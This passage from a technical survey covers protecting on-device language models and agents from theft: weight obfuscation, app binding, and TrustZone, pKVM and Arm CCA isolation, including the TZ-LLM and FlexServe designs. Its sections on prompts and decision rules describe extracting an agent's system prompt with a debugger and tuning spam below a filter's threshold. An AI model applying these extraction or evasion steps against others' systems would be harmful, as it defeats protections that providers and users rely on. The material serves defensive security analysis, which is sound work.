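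Much of this difficulty comes from a lack of tools. For example, Apple does not document the format of its compiled models, and no public decompiler existed for it, so Agyemang and colleagues wrote their own converter. They used it to turn 155 compiled bundles into models that standard software on a Mac could load and run.

The survey by Huang and colleagues collects the measured effects and overhead of these tools and of MMGuard, which ties a model to its app.

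| Tool | Measured effect | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | Structural similarity to the original falls to 0.67 | About 1% more latency, about 20% more memory and 3.2–59.8 MB of extra package size |
| DynaMO | An attacker extracts 52.52% of weights instead of 98.76% | 28.1% more memory |
| CustomDLCoder | No model file remains for an attacker to parse | The provider must generate and ship native code |
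| MMGuard | Stolen models lose accuracy and altered ones refuse to start | Startup takes 50–69% longer (449 ms on average); automatic protection worked in 37 of 43 apps |

DynaMO is an improvement, but it left more than half of the weights exposed. Its memory overhead would also matter more for a language model. An overhead of 28.1% on 8 GB of weights would take up more than 2 GB on a phone with 12 GB of memory. This estimate is rough because, as Huang and colleagues note, research in this area has concentrated on image models.

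All three obfuscation tools let the attacker inspect every step of the computation, whereas weight obfuscation for an untrusted accelerator keeps the secret transformation inside a TEE.

### Tying a model to one app

MMGuard ties a model to its app rather than trying to make the weights unintelligible to everyone. It derives a key from information about the app and its owner's signature, then rewrites selected layers so that they can unpack their weights correctly only with that key. If a competitor moves the model to another app, its predictions become useless. When the original app starts, it also compares the model's cryptographic fingerprint with the expected one, and does not run the model if someone has altered it.

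Making a model depend on the identity of one app makes a common and easy kind of theft harder, in which an app uses a model licence copied from another company's app. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies' apps used the same model licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. The supplier meant the licence check to control who could decrypt the model, but app developers shipped the licence in a form that others could copy.

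The genuine app still has to generate the key, check the fingerprint and unpack the weights, and the device owner can observe each step. Huang and colleagues conclude that an attacker can reverse engineer the checks, modify the app or insert code into it while it runs. The attacker might also wait until the genuine app has unpacked the weights and then copy them, as Sun and colleagues did with decrypted files. Keeping the key in secure hardware would make it harder to steal, but the attacker could still copy the unpacked weights if they went back to ordinary memory.

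### Prompts, scripts and decision rules

Agent code is easier to steal than model weights because a thief can use even part of a system prompt after seeing it once, while a model may not run at all with only half its weights.

Some developers leave prompts in configuration files. Dejan's undated article *What does Gemini think about your brand?* reconstructs Chrome's scam-detection prompt from a file named on_device_model_execution_config.pb. The prompt instructed Gemini Nano to read a web page's text, name the brand it represented and summarise the page's purpose in one sentence. A separate classifier then used those two answers to judge the page. A scammer who reads the prompt learns which facts the page's wording has to disguise. Hanff's log from April 2026 shows that Chrome placed a file with the same name beside the weights, but not what the file contained.

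Decision rules can leak in the same way. On their iOS 26.1 test device, Agyemang and colleagues found a settings file for Apple's US English text-message filter. It showed that the filter labels a message as promotional only if the model gives it a score of at least 0.85, and that Apple had left the lists of additional text rules empty. A spammer with the model and this file could test messages offline until they scored below 0.85, knowing that no text rule would catch them. The filter is much simpler than an agent, but an agent's spending limits or confirmation rules would be just as exposed in a file like this.

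Developers also ship details that their product does not need. All 166 bundles in Apple's newer program format contained an internal build label, which outsiders could use to link releases and identify unannounced models. Agyemang and colleagues reported the labels to Apple, which declined to treat them as a security problem. An agent provider can prevent such leaks by removing unneeded data before release.

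Bundled scripts are harder to protect. A build tool can make the logic tedious to follow by shortening variable names and rearranging the code, but it cannot freely rewrite the system prompt, because different wording may change what the model does. Compiling the agent to native code hides the logic better, but the prompt usually remains in the program as ordinary text unless the developer encrypts it.

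Encryption protects the prompt only until the agent passes it to the inference engine in readable form. An owner can attach a debugger at that point, much as Pastuszak did with Core ML, and read the system prompt along with the user's request. By repeating this for each step of a task and recording the tool calls that follow, the owner can also work out many of the agent's rules without decompiling its code.

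## Choosing the hardware boundary

A provider who wants to keep weights from the kernel needs a barrier that the kernel cannot remove. Arm-based phones have three candidates: TrustZone, pKVM and Arm's CCA. They differ in how they handle a simple attack, in which Android's kernel adds an entry to its own address tables for the memory that holds the weights, then tries to read them.

### TrustZone

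Android runs in TrustZone's normal world, also called the non-secure state. In the secure world, a small separate operating system runs trusted applications such as key storage and copy protection for films.

When Android needs a trusted application, it executes an instruction called a secure monitor call. This passes control to the secure monitor, firmware that runs at EL3. The monitor saves the contents of the processor's registers, loads those of the secure world and switches the processor to the secure state. It has to do this carefully because, as Arm explains, the two worlds share most of the registers.

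The TrustZone Address Space Controller protects eight contiguous regions of physical memory, according to Wang and colleagues, who built TZ-LLM. In the attack above, the kernel's new table entry is valid, so the processor translates the address, but the controller rejects the request because it is labeled non-secure. The controller also rejects DMA requests from any device that the firmware has not marked as secure.

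A separate controller, the TrustZone Protection Controller, protects the devices themselves. A driver operates a device by writing commands to its control registers, so if Android could write to the registers of a secure NPU, it could make the NPU copy the weights out. The controller blocks those writes.

Secure memory regions must be contiguous, which makes it hard to fit a language model in them. Free memory on a running phone is scattered in small pieces, so manufacturers usually reserve the secure regions at startup and keep them small. *GuaranTEE* (Siby, Abdollahi et al., 2024) gives a size of 16 to 64 MB for OP-TEE, a widely used secure-world operating system. An 8 GB model is at least 125 times that size, but TZ-LLM can enlarge its secure region while the phone is running.

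Outside developers also need the manufacturer's permission. *Aster* (Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is partly because of the hardware, which lets the secure world read all normal memory but stops the normal world from reading secure memory. A flaw in one company's trusted application could therefore expose everything on the phone, so manufacturers restrict and vet the applications they admit. Trusted applications also rely on the same secure-world operating system to keep them apart. If two rival model providers were both admitted, a bug in one provider's code could put the other's weights at risk.

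Attestation is weak for a similar reason. On many TrustZone devices, software in the secure world produces the attestation report, so an attacker who has taken over that software can sign a false one.

### pKVM and protected virtual machines

pKVM runs in the normal world at EL2, one privilege level above Android's kernel. The Android Virtualization Framework (AVF) uses this small hypervisor to run protected virtual machines beside Android.

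pKVM hides memory with second-stage page tables, which the kernel cannot change. The kernel's own tables give only an intermediate address, which the processor then looks up in pKVM's tables. When the kernel tries to read the weights, its own table entry works, but pKVM's tables contain no matching entry for Android and the read fails.

*ASGARD*, by Moon, Kim and colleagues, presents a system for running models in such virtual machines and describes the rules behind the tables. Every page of physical memory has exactly one owner, which may be Android, a protected virtual machine or pKVM. After Android donates pages to a new virtual machine, it can no longer read them. The virtual machine can lend some pages back, for example to exchange prompts and answers. Android can reclaim any page because it still manages the phone's memory, but pKVM wipes the page first.

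Second-stage tables do not restrict DMA, so pKVM also controls the IOMMU, which translates addresses for devices. pKVM requires every DMA-capable device to be behind an IOMMU.

This design suits large models better than TrustZone does. The tables work page by page, so the memory need not be contiguous, and a virtual machine can be as large as the phone's free memory allows. It can also run ordinary software. Moon and colleagues gave a protected virtual machine direct control of an NPU and used the chip maker's existing driver unmodified. The extra address translation slows everything else on the phone. On TZ-LLM's test board, Wang and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.0% across the Geekbench tests and 9.8% in the worst one.

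At least through Android 16, Google reserved the interface that starts protected virtual machines for system and preinstalled apps. A model provider whose app comes from the Play Store therefore needs an agreement with Google or the phone's manufacturer. The provider also needs to know which hypervisor the phone uses, because the Android Virtualization Framework supports more than one, including Qualcomm's Gunyah.

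Anyone who relies on a protected virtual machine must trust pKVM, the firmware at EL3 and the whole secure world. The secure world can read normal memory, including that of protected virtual machines and pKVM itself, so a provider who chooses pKVM to avoid TrustZone's buggy applications is still exposed to them.

### Do protected virtual machines lack hardware protection?

Android uses hardware to protect its isolated virtual machines. The processor's memory management unit checks every access by Android's kernel against pKVM's tables, and the IOMMU checks every access by a device. The kernel cannot switch either of them off. Abdollahi and colleagues write in the AgenTEE paper that these virtual machines "are not protected by hardware-enforced mechanisms", which is wrong if taken literally.

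Security relies on the hypervisor, because pKVM alone controls what the page tables contain and the hardware enforces whatever is in them. If an attacker finds a bug that lets Android change one entry, the hardware will enforce the changed entry. Moon and colleagues call such virtual machines "software-secure" because they resist privileged software but not someone with physical access to the chips.

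CCA adds a check that the hypervisor cannot change, which gives a provider an extra layer of protection against Android. But CCA separates realms from one another using second-stage tables written by trusted software, as pKVM does. A provider worried about a rival's realm therefore gets roughly the same kind of protection as with pKVM, although different software controls the tables.

### Arm CCA and realms

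CCA keeps the normal and secure worlds and adds two more. Realms run in the realm world, and the firmware at EL3 runs in the root world. Arm's rules for memory access are as follows:

| Software running in | Normal memory | Secure memory | Realm memory | Root memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world | Yes | No | No | No |
| Secure world | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Realm world | Yes | No | Yes | No |
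| Root world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The processor enforces these rules with granule protection checks. A granule is a block of memory, 4 KB at the smallest setting. A set of tables records which world each granule belongs to, and only root firmware can write them. After address translation, the processor compares the world the request is for with the world in the table and blocks the access if they differ. Even if the kernel and the hypervisor together create a valid address for the weights, the read fails. The secure world cannot read them either, which is an improvement on pKVM.

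Granule checks cannot separate two realms because both are in the realm world. The Realm Management Monitor (RMM), a small piece of firmware at EL2 in that world, keeps them apart with second-stage translation tables. It requires each page of realm memory to belong to a single realm or to the RMM itself.

The ordinary hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time. Kuhne and colleagues and Siby and colleagues describe how it starts a realm without being able to read it:

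1. The hypervisor offers some pages of normal memory to the realm world.
2. The RMM calls the root firmware, which changes the owner of those pages in the granule tables.
3. The hypervisor requests that the RMM copy the starting software into the pages. The RMM adds them to the realm's tables and includes their contents in a cryptographic measurement.
4. The hypervisor activates the realm. From then on it can give the realm processor time, but it cannot add starting content.
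5. The realm obtains an attestation report from the RMM and sends it to the provider. One part of the report covers the device's hardware and firmware, and the other covers the realm.

When the realm ends, the firmware erases its pages before Android gets them back.

The launch measurement covers only what was in the realm at activation, so the measured software has to check any weights that arrive later. Delivering the weights later also lets a provider publish the starting software for inspection, because that software need not contain any secrets.

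According to Arm's guide, a system with these extensions must encrypt external memory, with a separate key or an equivalent adjustment for each world. Someone who probes the memory chips in a laboratory should therefore see ciphertext. But the guide says only that such systems "potentially" check memory integrity, so an attacker may still be able to restore old memory contents.

The basic extension blocks all devices from realm memory, so an NPU needs further support to access it. Arm added requirements for assigning devices to realms to its system architecture in November 2023, and extended them in December 2025 to devices that share the processor's caches (Arm, 2025). Armv9.6, a later version of the processor architecture, introduces memory that selected trusted devices can use but no software on the processor can read. Arm gives decrypted video as an example of what this memory could hold.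 It could perhaps also hold weights for an NPU, although they would still need a protected route into it.

The access rules also raise a concern for the phone's owner, because they let the realm world read normal memory. The RMM limits what each realm can reach, but a compromised RMM could read all of Android's memory. Kuhne and colleagues propose giving each processor core its own granule tables, so that a core running protected code cannot reach Android's memory. They built this only on a simulator. Armv9.5 has an option to block both the secure and realm worlds from accessing some normal memory, which would help on chips that include it.

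### How much code a provider has to trust

AgenTEE puts the RMM at about 27,000 lines of code, compared with about 300,000 for the hypervisor, which no longer has to be trusted under CCA. Smaller programs tend to have fewer bugs and are easier to review, so this is an advantage over a conventional virtual machine.

The figure of 300,000 lines is for a full hypervisor, not for pKVM. Moon and colleagues explain that pKVM also leaves most of the hypervisor's work in Android's untrusted kernel and keeps only a small part at EL2. The figure is therefore little help in judging which of the two mobile designs has less code for a provider to trust.

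The figure of 27,000 lines also excludes the firmware at EL3, which everyone must trust under CCA as well. Siby and colleagues cite a count of 210,000 lines for one TrustZone system, with 100,000 in the secure monitor and 110,000 in the secure-world operating system. If a CCA phone's EL3 firmware were as large as that monitor, the total would be about 127,000 lines, which is a rough estimate but a fairer comparison with TrustZone's 210,000.

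A bug in the software inside the boundary could also leak the weights, and a realm or protected virtual machine usually contains a complete Linux system as well as the inference engine. Moon and colleagues treat this as a drawback of using virtual machines and reduced their image to about 17 MB.

### What two simulator studies found

GuaranTEE was an early attempt to run a whole model in a realm. It involves a model provider, a client device and a trusted verifier that supplies the realm's starting software. After the realm passes attestation, the model arrives over an encrypted connection. Apps in the normal world send inputs and receive answers through a shared folder. The weights stay hidden from Android, but Android can read or change everything in the folder.

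Siby and colleagues had no CCA hardware, so they used Arm's simulator, which counts instructions accurately but does not predict running time. They tested MobileNet, a 16 MB image-recognition model. Each inference took about 362 million instructions in a realm and 222 million in an ordinary virtual machine, a ratio of 1.62. Starting a realm took 26.6 times as many instructions as starting the ordinary machine. This ratio rose to 37.5 when they enlarged the startup software from 98 to 139 MB, so they advise providers to keep it small. The prototype lacks attestation, the step that decides whether a provider should release its weights, because the simulator did not have the necessary security module.

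*An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) used the same design with eight models and better tracing tools. The largest was TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, in a realm with 2 GB of memory. Realms needed 17 to 22% more instructions than ordinary virtual machines. Most of the extra work came from interrupts, which pass through the RMM before they reach the hypervisor.

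Both studies tested the same version of MobileNet, yet the overhead fell from 62% in GuaranTEE to about 21% in the later study. This was mainly because the ordinary virtual machine's count rose from 222 to 289 million instructions, while the realm's fell only from 362 to 352 million. GuaranTEE's count for the ordinary machine also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 46.5 million. The lower estimate is probably the better one, though neither shows how long a real phone would take. Ozkan and Jeong report up to 10% overhead for inference and up to 90% for loading a model, but they too used an emulator.

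The 2025 study also measured a privacy benefit against membership inference attacks, in which someone tries to work out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. The researchers compared an attacker who could inspect the model's internals with one who could only submit inputs and see the predicted label, as a realm would allow. The realm reduced the attacker's success rate by 12.4 percentage points for one image model and 4.2 points for the other, an average of 8.3.

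In three of the 18 comparisons, however, the attacker with full access did worse, though a competent attacker could have done at least as well by ignoring the internals and using the simpler attack. The average is therefore an imprecise measure of how much protection a realm adds. It also concerns training data in small image models, not the theft of a language model's weights.

### Realm hardware in late 2026

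Abdollahi and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no native CCA hardware was commercially available, and ran AgenTEE on OpenCCA, a prototype that imitates CCA on a cheap development board. *Announcing Cobalt 200* (Bilgin and Stemen, 2025) had already reported, however, that Microsoft's Cobalt 200 server chip implements CCA and that the first production servers were running in the company's data centres. Customers could not rent them yet. Microsoft (2026) opened an early preview in June, and *How Arm Neoverse CSS-based Microsoft Cobalt 200 virtual machines accelerate cloud* (Nori, 2026) described the machines as available in November.

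Hardware that supports CCA existed when the AgenTEE paper appeared, but an outside researcher could not simply have bought or rented it. Even now, a customer who rents a Cobalt 200 virtual machine should check whether Microsoft lets it run as a realm, because a cloud service may not offer CCA even if its chips support it.

No phone or laptop appears to offer realms to developers as of late 2026. Ozkan and Jeong work for Samsung, one of the largest phone makers, and were still using an emulator in June. Developers were still posting patches for Linux to host realms on the linux-arm-kernel mailing list in May, although a manufacturer could ship its own version sooner. A phone chip labeled "Armv9" may lack CCA, which WikiChip Fuse's *Arm Introduces Its Confidential Compute Architecture* describes as an optional feature of Armv9.2.

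Developers who want to prepare for CCA can use *virtCCA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which reproduces CCA's programming interface on Arm servers that have only TrustZone. Software written for it should be easier to move to real realms later. Its protection comes from TrustZone's hardware and a trusted monitor, so a provider shouldn't assume it has CCA's granule checks.

CCA hardware permits developers to work without the business agreements that TrustZone requires, and Siby and colleagues expect this to happen. However, the hypervisor has to start each realm, and the company that controls a phone's hypervisor decides which apps may request one. Google restricts protected virtual machines by policy, and a phone maker could apply the same policy to realms.

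### Apple devices and Windows laptops

Apple's Secure Enclave is a separate processor inside Apple's chips, with its own memory protection and operating system. Apps can use it to create and store cryptographic keys, but Apple doesn't let outside developers run their own programs there, so it cannot host a third party's model. It could hold a key that decrypts a model file, but the decrypted weights would still go into ordinary memory.

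Windows is more open to outside developers. They can create a virtualization-based security (VBS) enclave, which is a protected region inside an ordinary Windows program, provided they have the code signed through Microsoft's system. The Windows hypervisor hides the enclave from the rest of the program and from the Windows kernel, much as pKVM hides a virtual machine from Android.

Code in a VBS enclave runs on the main processor and can use only a limited set of Windows functions. It cannot directly operate a graphics chip or NPU, which matters for long prompts because the NPU on TZ-LLM's board processed prompts 12.5 times as fast as the main processor. A VBS enclave could hold a small model, or an agent's spending limits and decision rules, but if the main model runs outside the enclave, the system prompt has to leave it in readable form.

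Intel has deprecated SGX, its hardware enclave technology, on end-user devices (Abdollahi et al., 2025), so a new product for laptops should not depend on it.

### Matching the boundary to the provider

A phone maker that wants to protect its own language model should probably start with pKVM. pKVM has room for the weights and can run existing software, and a model packaged as a virtual machine should be easier to move to a realm when the hardware arrives. The maker also controls the secure world, so it can judge the risk of trusting it. An independent provider needs a partner for any of the phone options. If it cannot accept the secure world as part of the trusted base, it has to wait for CCA phones or keep its most valuable assets on a server.

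| Boundary | Adversary stopped | Memory limit | Accelerator access | Attestation | Availability to an outside provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustZone | Compromised Android kernel, but not compromised secure-world software | Often 16–64 MB; more requires contiguous memory | Possible if the firmware assigns the NPU to the secure world | Depends on the manufacturer; often relies on secure-world software | Widespread in phones, but needs the manufacturer's permission |
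| pKVM | Compromised Android kernel, but not the secure world or a laboratory | The phone's free memory | Demonstrated in the ASGARD prototype | Yes, including the phone's boot state | On supported Android phones; system and preinstalled apps only, at least through Android 16 |
| CCA realm | Compromised kernel, hypervisor or secure world; memory encryption also hinders chip probing | The device's free memory | Needs the device-assignment extension | Yes, for both the platform and the realm | Server chips exist; no known phone or laptop |
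| Apple Secure Enclave | Compromised kernel, for keys only | No third-party programs | None for third parties | Cannot attest a third party's model | Key operations only |
| Windows VBS enclave | Compromised Windows kernel, but not the hypervisor | Size fixed when the program creates the enclave | No direct access | Yes, but the provider must also verify how the PC started | Open to developers on supported versions of Windows |

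## Running the whole model inside protected memory

TrustZone's secure world normally has too little memory for a language model and no access to the NPU. Wang and colleagues measured the delay when a model runs there anyway, and built TZ-LLM to reduce it.

### An 11.6-second cold start

Their example is Llama-3-8B with 8-bit weights and a 512-token prompt. They ran it on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a development board with 16 GB of memory. The weights, KV cache and other working data take up 8.4 GB, more than half of the total. If the secure world kept that much permanently, ordinary apps would run short, so the simplest design claims the memory when a request arrives and returns it after the answer. Every request then begins with a cold start:

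| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Start the inference engine, read the model's description and prepare its vocabulary | 2.3 s |
| Obtain contiguous memory | Up to 4.2 s |
| Read the encrypted weights from flash | About 4.2 s |
| Decrypt the weights | 0.9 s |
| Total | 11.6 s |

The flash figure is what remains of the total after the other three steps:

$$11.6 - 2.3 - 4.2 - 0.9 = 4.2\ \text{s}$$

It fits the hardware, because 8 GB takes about 4 seconds to read at the board's 2 GB per second.

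Allocating memory takes as long as reading the file because TrustZone can protect only a few contiguous regions. Linux sets aside an area for large contiguous requests but lets ordinary programs use it until the secure world needs it. The kernel then has to copy every occupied page elsewhere and update the tables that point to those pages.

Prefill on the main processor then takes another 164 seconds, so the user waits almost three minutes for the first word. The cold start is about 7% of that wait. The board's NPU processes prompts 12.5 times as fast, which would cut prefill to about 13 seconds. The cold start would then be nearly half of the wait, so a usable system needs both the NPU and a faster way to load the weights.

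### Loading later layers while computing earlier ones

Before each calculation, TZ-LLM has to obtain memory, read the weights from flash and decrypt them. A model like Llama uses its weights in the same order for every prompt, one layer after another, so TZ-LLM can load later layers while the NPU works on earlier ones. Wang and colleagues call this pipelined restoration.

The main processor is the busiest part of this pipeline. It moves pages to free up memory, decrypts weights and does some of the model's arithmetic, such as attention, while the NPU does the matrix multiplications. TZ-LLM runs the model's arithmetic whenever some is ready, and otherwise prepares the weights needed soonest. It divides this preparation into small pieces so that the processor can quickly interrupt it when arithmetic becomes ready. These interruptions reduced the time to first token, the delay between sending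 a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer, by up to 16.2%. In tests with a fifth of the weights already in memory, the delay was at most 10.4% above the theoretical minimum for any schedule.

TZ-LLM avoids most of the 2.3-second startup by saving a snapshot of the initialized engine to flash and restoring it for each request.

The NPU is still idle until the first layer loads. TZ-LLM therefore keeps some early layers cached in secure memory after an answer and releases that memory gradually as the normal world runs short of it. Early layers are the best to keep because the NPU can process them while the later ones load. The delay falls roughly in proportion as the cache grows, until all the remaining layers can load during the computation. Beyond that point, a larger cache brings little benefit.

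Longer prompts require more arithmetic, so more of the weights can be loaded while it runs. With a 512-token prompt, TZ-LLM took 13.0 to 18.9% longer to produce the first token than an unprotected engine with all its weights already in memory. With short prompts, the overhead reached 8.5 times.

A faster NPU also leaves less time to load weights while it processes the prompt. At the 1,473 tokens per second that Dong and Jiang measured for a 4-billion-parameter model on a phone, a 512-token prompt takes about 0.35 seconds. Reading that model's 4 GB of 8-bit weights would take 2 seconds at the board's flash speed, so the user would have to wait for most of the loading. But the 11,400-token prompts of the phone agent T3A would take almost 8 seconds, long enough to hide all of the loading. These estimates combine figures from different devices, but they suggest that encrypted loading may add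 very little delay for an agent with long prompts, while an app for short questions needs a cache.

### Secure memory that grows at one end

TZ-LLM keeps the weights in one protected region and the KV cache and working data in another. The secure-world operating system resizes these regions through an interface that Wang and colleagues call "extend and shrink".

Extending a region takes two calls. In the first, the secure-world system requests memory directly after the end of the existing region. It checks the address it receives, because a compromised kernel could return memory somewhere else. The new memory is still unprotected, so the normal file system can read the encrypted weights into it. The second call moves the region's boundary to enclose the new memory, and TZ-LLM decrypts the contents only after that. The kernel therefore handles only encrypted data, and no second copy of the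 weights is needed. A checksum shows whether the kernel supplied the wrong data.

To shrink a region, the secure-world system wipes the memory at the region's end and returns it. Weights arrive in layer order and leave in reverse order, so the region never has holes. This keeps the changes to the most sensitive code small. Wang and colleagues added 112 lines to a secure-world system of about 17,000 lines.

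The kernel can still observe how much memory each extension adds and how long each protected NPU job takes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may reveal the model's structure, though not the values of its weights. They suggest hiding these patterns with dummy loads and calculations, which would use up some of the time the pipeline saves.

### Handing over the NPU

Phone makers usually assign the NPU to the normal world, where apps use it for tasks such as improving photos. SecDeep, an earlier research system, assigned accelerators permanently to the secure world, so ordinary apps could not use them freely. StrongBox let both worlds share a graphics processor, but Moon and colleagues object that it needed substantial changes to the secure monitor.

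Another option is to install a complete NPU driver in each world. For the Rockchip NPU on TZ-LLM's board, this would add over 60,000 lines to the trusted code. Each switch between drivers would also take 32 milliseconds, because the driver taking over has to initialize the NPU again.

TZ-LLM divides the driver's work instead. The ordinary driver still manages power, clock frequency and the queue of jobs. A secure driver of about 1,000 lines prepares each protected job, starts it and receives the signal that it has finished. The two drivers hand over the NPU in this order:

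1. The secure driver stores the job's instructions and data in secure memory, gives the job a sequence number, and puts an empty "shadow job" in the ordinary driver's queue.
2. When the shadow job's turn comes, the ordinary driver calls the secure driver.
3. The secure driver blocks the normal world from the NPU's control registers and redirects the NPU's interrupts to the secure world.
4. The secure driver waits for any ordinary job still running on the NPU to finish.
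5. The secure driver gives the NPU access to the secure memory that the job needs.
6. The secure driver checks that the job is genuine, has not already run and is next in sequence, then starts it.
7. When the job finishes, the secure driver removes the NPU's access to secure memory and returns the NPU to the normal world. The ordinary driver discards the shadow job and continues with its queue.

The kernel could exploit a different order. If the secure driver waited for old jobs to finish before it blocked the registers, the kernel could start a new job between the two steps. If the driver opened secure memory before an old job had finished, that job could copy the weights into ordinary memory.

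The secure driver runs without the privileges of the secure-world system, and the NPU can reach only the regions that hold the model's data. A flaw in the driver should therefore not expose another trusted application's payment key. The switching took up 2.3 to 5.7% of decoding time. When an image-recognition app shared the NPU with the model, TZ-LLM slowed the app by at most 3.8% more than ordinary sharing did.

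### FlexServe: memory the kernel can reclaim but not read

Jinyu Gu and Zhichao Hua worked on both TZ-LLM and FlexServe, a later system that does not use the large contiguous region. Wu and colleagues describe FlexServe as running the inference engine in the secure world while keeping the weights and KV cache in scattered pages of what TrustZone classes as normal memory. A small monitor at EL2 stops the kernel from reading those pages by removing them from its second-stage page tables. The engine can still read them because TrustZone lets the secure world read normal memory.

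Since the pages can be anywhere, the kernel doesn't have to move other programs' data. Allocating 8 GB took 0.57 seconds, compared with 6.44 seconds for contiguous memory on the same board.

The kernel still decides how much memory the model may keep. When the phone runs short, the kernel requests some pages back and the engine chooses which ones to release. It releases weights first, because flash already holds an encrypted copy and the pages only need wiping. The engine has to encrypt and save KV cache pages before releasing them. The kernel can assign the released pages to another program immediately, while FlexServe wipes them in the background. If the program tries to use a page before it is wiped, the monitor blocks it until the wipe finishes. This reduced the time to release 128 MB from 74.69 to 2.89 milliseconds.

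FlexServe reuses the ordinary NPU driver. For a protected job, the monitor hides the driver's code, its data and the NPU's registers from the kernel, and runs the driver in a sandbox with its own page tables. The monitor also limits the NPU to the protected pages, so the NPU cannot copy weights into ordinary memory. Switching between ordinary and protected modes takes 0.21 milliseconds.

This avoids writing a second driver, but a compromised kernel could have altered the driver before the monitor took it over, and Wu and colleagues do not describe a check for this. With the NPU confined to protected pages, an altered driver should not be able to use the NPU to export the weights, though it might still cause wrong answers.

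Other devices could read the protected pages by DMA, so the monitor hides the IOMMU's registers to intercept the kernel's attempts to change the IOMMU's settings. It then removes any entries that would let a device reach those pages.

Second-stage tables slow ordinary apps slightly, so FlexServe switches them off after a period without requests. While they are off, the kernel could tamper with the monitor's EL2 code. To detect this, a second part of the monitor at EL3 records a cryptographic fingerprint of that code and the tables before FlexServe switches the tables off, and checks it before protection resumes. Restoring the tables and checking the fingerprint takes about 3 milliseconds.

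### Are second-stage tables worth their cost?

Wang and colleagues considered second-stage tables for TZ-LLM but rejected them, partly because they slow ordinary apps. Whenever the processor has no recent translation for an address, it has to search two sets of tables instead of one. Large table entries reduce the slowdown, but after the system allocated memory for the model, most of the entries on their board covered only 4 KB. Apps ran 2.0% slower on average and 9.8% slower in the worst test, and the slowdown lasts as long as the tables are on. Moving pages for TZ-LLM slowed apps by up to 6.7%, but only during prefill.

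They also object that second-stage tables do not stop DMA, so a privileged monitor must also supervise the device settings, which slows the normal world and adds trusted code.

FlexServe switches the tables off between requests to limit the slowdown they cause. With the tables on, Wu and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.46% on SPEC CPU 2017, a set of processor tests. But the kernel can read the model's pages once the tables are off, so FlexServe would have to wipe any cached weights first. Wang and colleagues made this point about such designs in general, and Wu and colleagues do not mention wiping when they describe the idle mode. A phone therefore can't keep weights ready in memory and also avoid the slowdown. Someone who uses an assistant all day would have the slowdown all day, while someone who uses it twice a day would wait for the weights to load each time.

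FlexServe deals with DMA by adding the kind of monitor that Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid. The whole monitor has about 4,500 lines of code. Intercepting changes to the IOMMU's registers is not enough, because the kernel could also edit a device table that is already in use. ASGARD prevents this by keeping the device tables in memory that only its hypervisor can change. Wu and colleagues write that FlexServe's monitor "tracks or validates" the tables' starting points, but they don't explain how it would catch a later edit. A manufacturer should find out whether it would before adopting the design.

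The runtime overhead matters less on a phone that already uses pKVM, because the phone's second-stage tables are already on. But pKVM and FlexServe's monitor both run at EL2, so the manufacturer would have to combine them. The manufacturer also could not use FlexServe's idle mode while another protected virtual machine was running.

With no other programs using memory, FlexServe started about as quickly as a comparable system with contiguous memory, but when memory use was heavier it was up to 3.05 times as fast. Heavy memory use is normal on phones. For example, a OnePlus 12 with 16 GB of memory had 8.83 GB in use immediately after startup. If its DMA checks are sound, FlexServe is probably the better design for a busy phone.

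### Two evaluations with different baselines

Both teams used development boards with fast solid-state drives, and neither tested a phone.

| | TZ-LLM | FlexServe |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Orange Pi 5 Plus, 16 GB of memory, NPU rated at 6 trillion operations per second | NanoPC-T6, 16 GB of memory, NPU with the same rating |
| Models | Four models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, at 8 bits | Models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, at 8 bits |
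| Time to first token, against a simple TrustZone design without an NPU | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 7.15 times as fast on average without a cache |
| Time to first token, against a TrustZone design with an NPU and pipelining | Not tested | 1.85 times as fast on average without a cache |
| Time to first token, against an unprotected engine that loads from flash | 5.2–28.3% longer | No average given |
| Decoding speed, against an unprotected engine | 1.3–4.9% slower | 0.57–6.29% slower |

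TZ-LLM's reduction of 76.1 to 90.9% means that it was about 4 to 11 times as fast as its simple baseline. This range is not comparable with FlexServe's main result, an average speedup of 10.05 times. TZ-LLM's tests filled between 6 and 13 GB of memory, depending on the model, to force the kernel to move pages, while FlexServe's tests used 8 GB of background load by default.

FlexServe's 10.05 also matches the plain average of three results: 7.15 without a cache, 8.84 with a 4 GB cache, and 14.15 for agent tasks that use several models in turn. In the agent tasks, FlexServe recognizes a familiar sequence and loads the next model while the current one is still generating text. The measurement for those tasks also runs until the last model's first token, so it includes the time earlier models took to generate their text. The 7.15 figure is therefore the best guide to how quickly a single model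 starts from flash.

The stronger baseline, which uses an NPU, pipelining and contiguous memory, resembles TZ-LLM, but Wu and colleagues did not run TZ-LLM itself. When they tested caching, their baseline kept all its weights, released them all, or released them after a fixed time, whereas TZ-LLM releases weights gradually as memory runs short. The 1.85× speedup is good evidence that using scattered memory helps, but it doesn't show how much faster FlexServe is than TZ-LLM.

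TZ-LLM's comparison with an unprotected engine that also loads from flash best shows providers how much protection slows a model down. With protection, the first token took 5.2 to 28.3% longer to appear, depending on the model and the type of prompt, and the rest of the text appeared almost as quickly as without it.

### Giving a protected virtual machine the NPU

pKVM normally assigns every device to Android. ASGARD extends it so that a protected virtual machine can take over the NPU. Moon and colleagues built it around three rules: the hypervisor controls every setting that affects isolation, only one virtual machine can hold the NPU at a time, and nothing from one user may remain in the NPU for the next.

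When a virtual machine requests the NPU, the hypervisor gives it access to the NPU's control registers and removes Android's access. It then sets the IOMMUs so that the NPU is the only device that can access the virtual machine's memory. When the virtual machine releases the NPU, the hypervisor removes the access it granted and resets the chip. Android can also forcibly take back the NPU, but the hypervisor performs the same reset first.

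Android still manages the NPU's power and clock. ASGARD therefore gives the virtual machine's unmodified driver false addresses for those controls, so the driver's attempts to use them have no effect. The design adds about 2,200 lines of code to a hypervisor of 12,000 lines. The model's owner must also trust the full driver.

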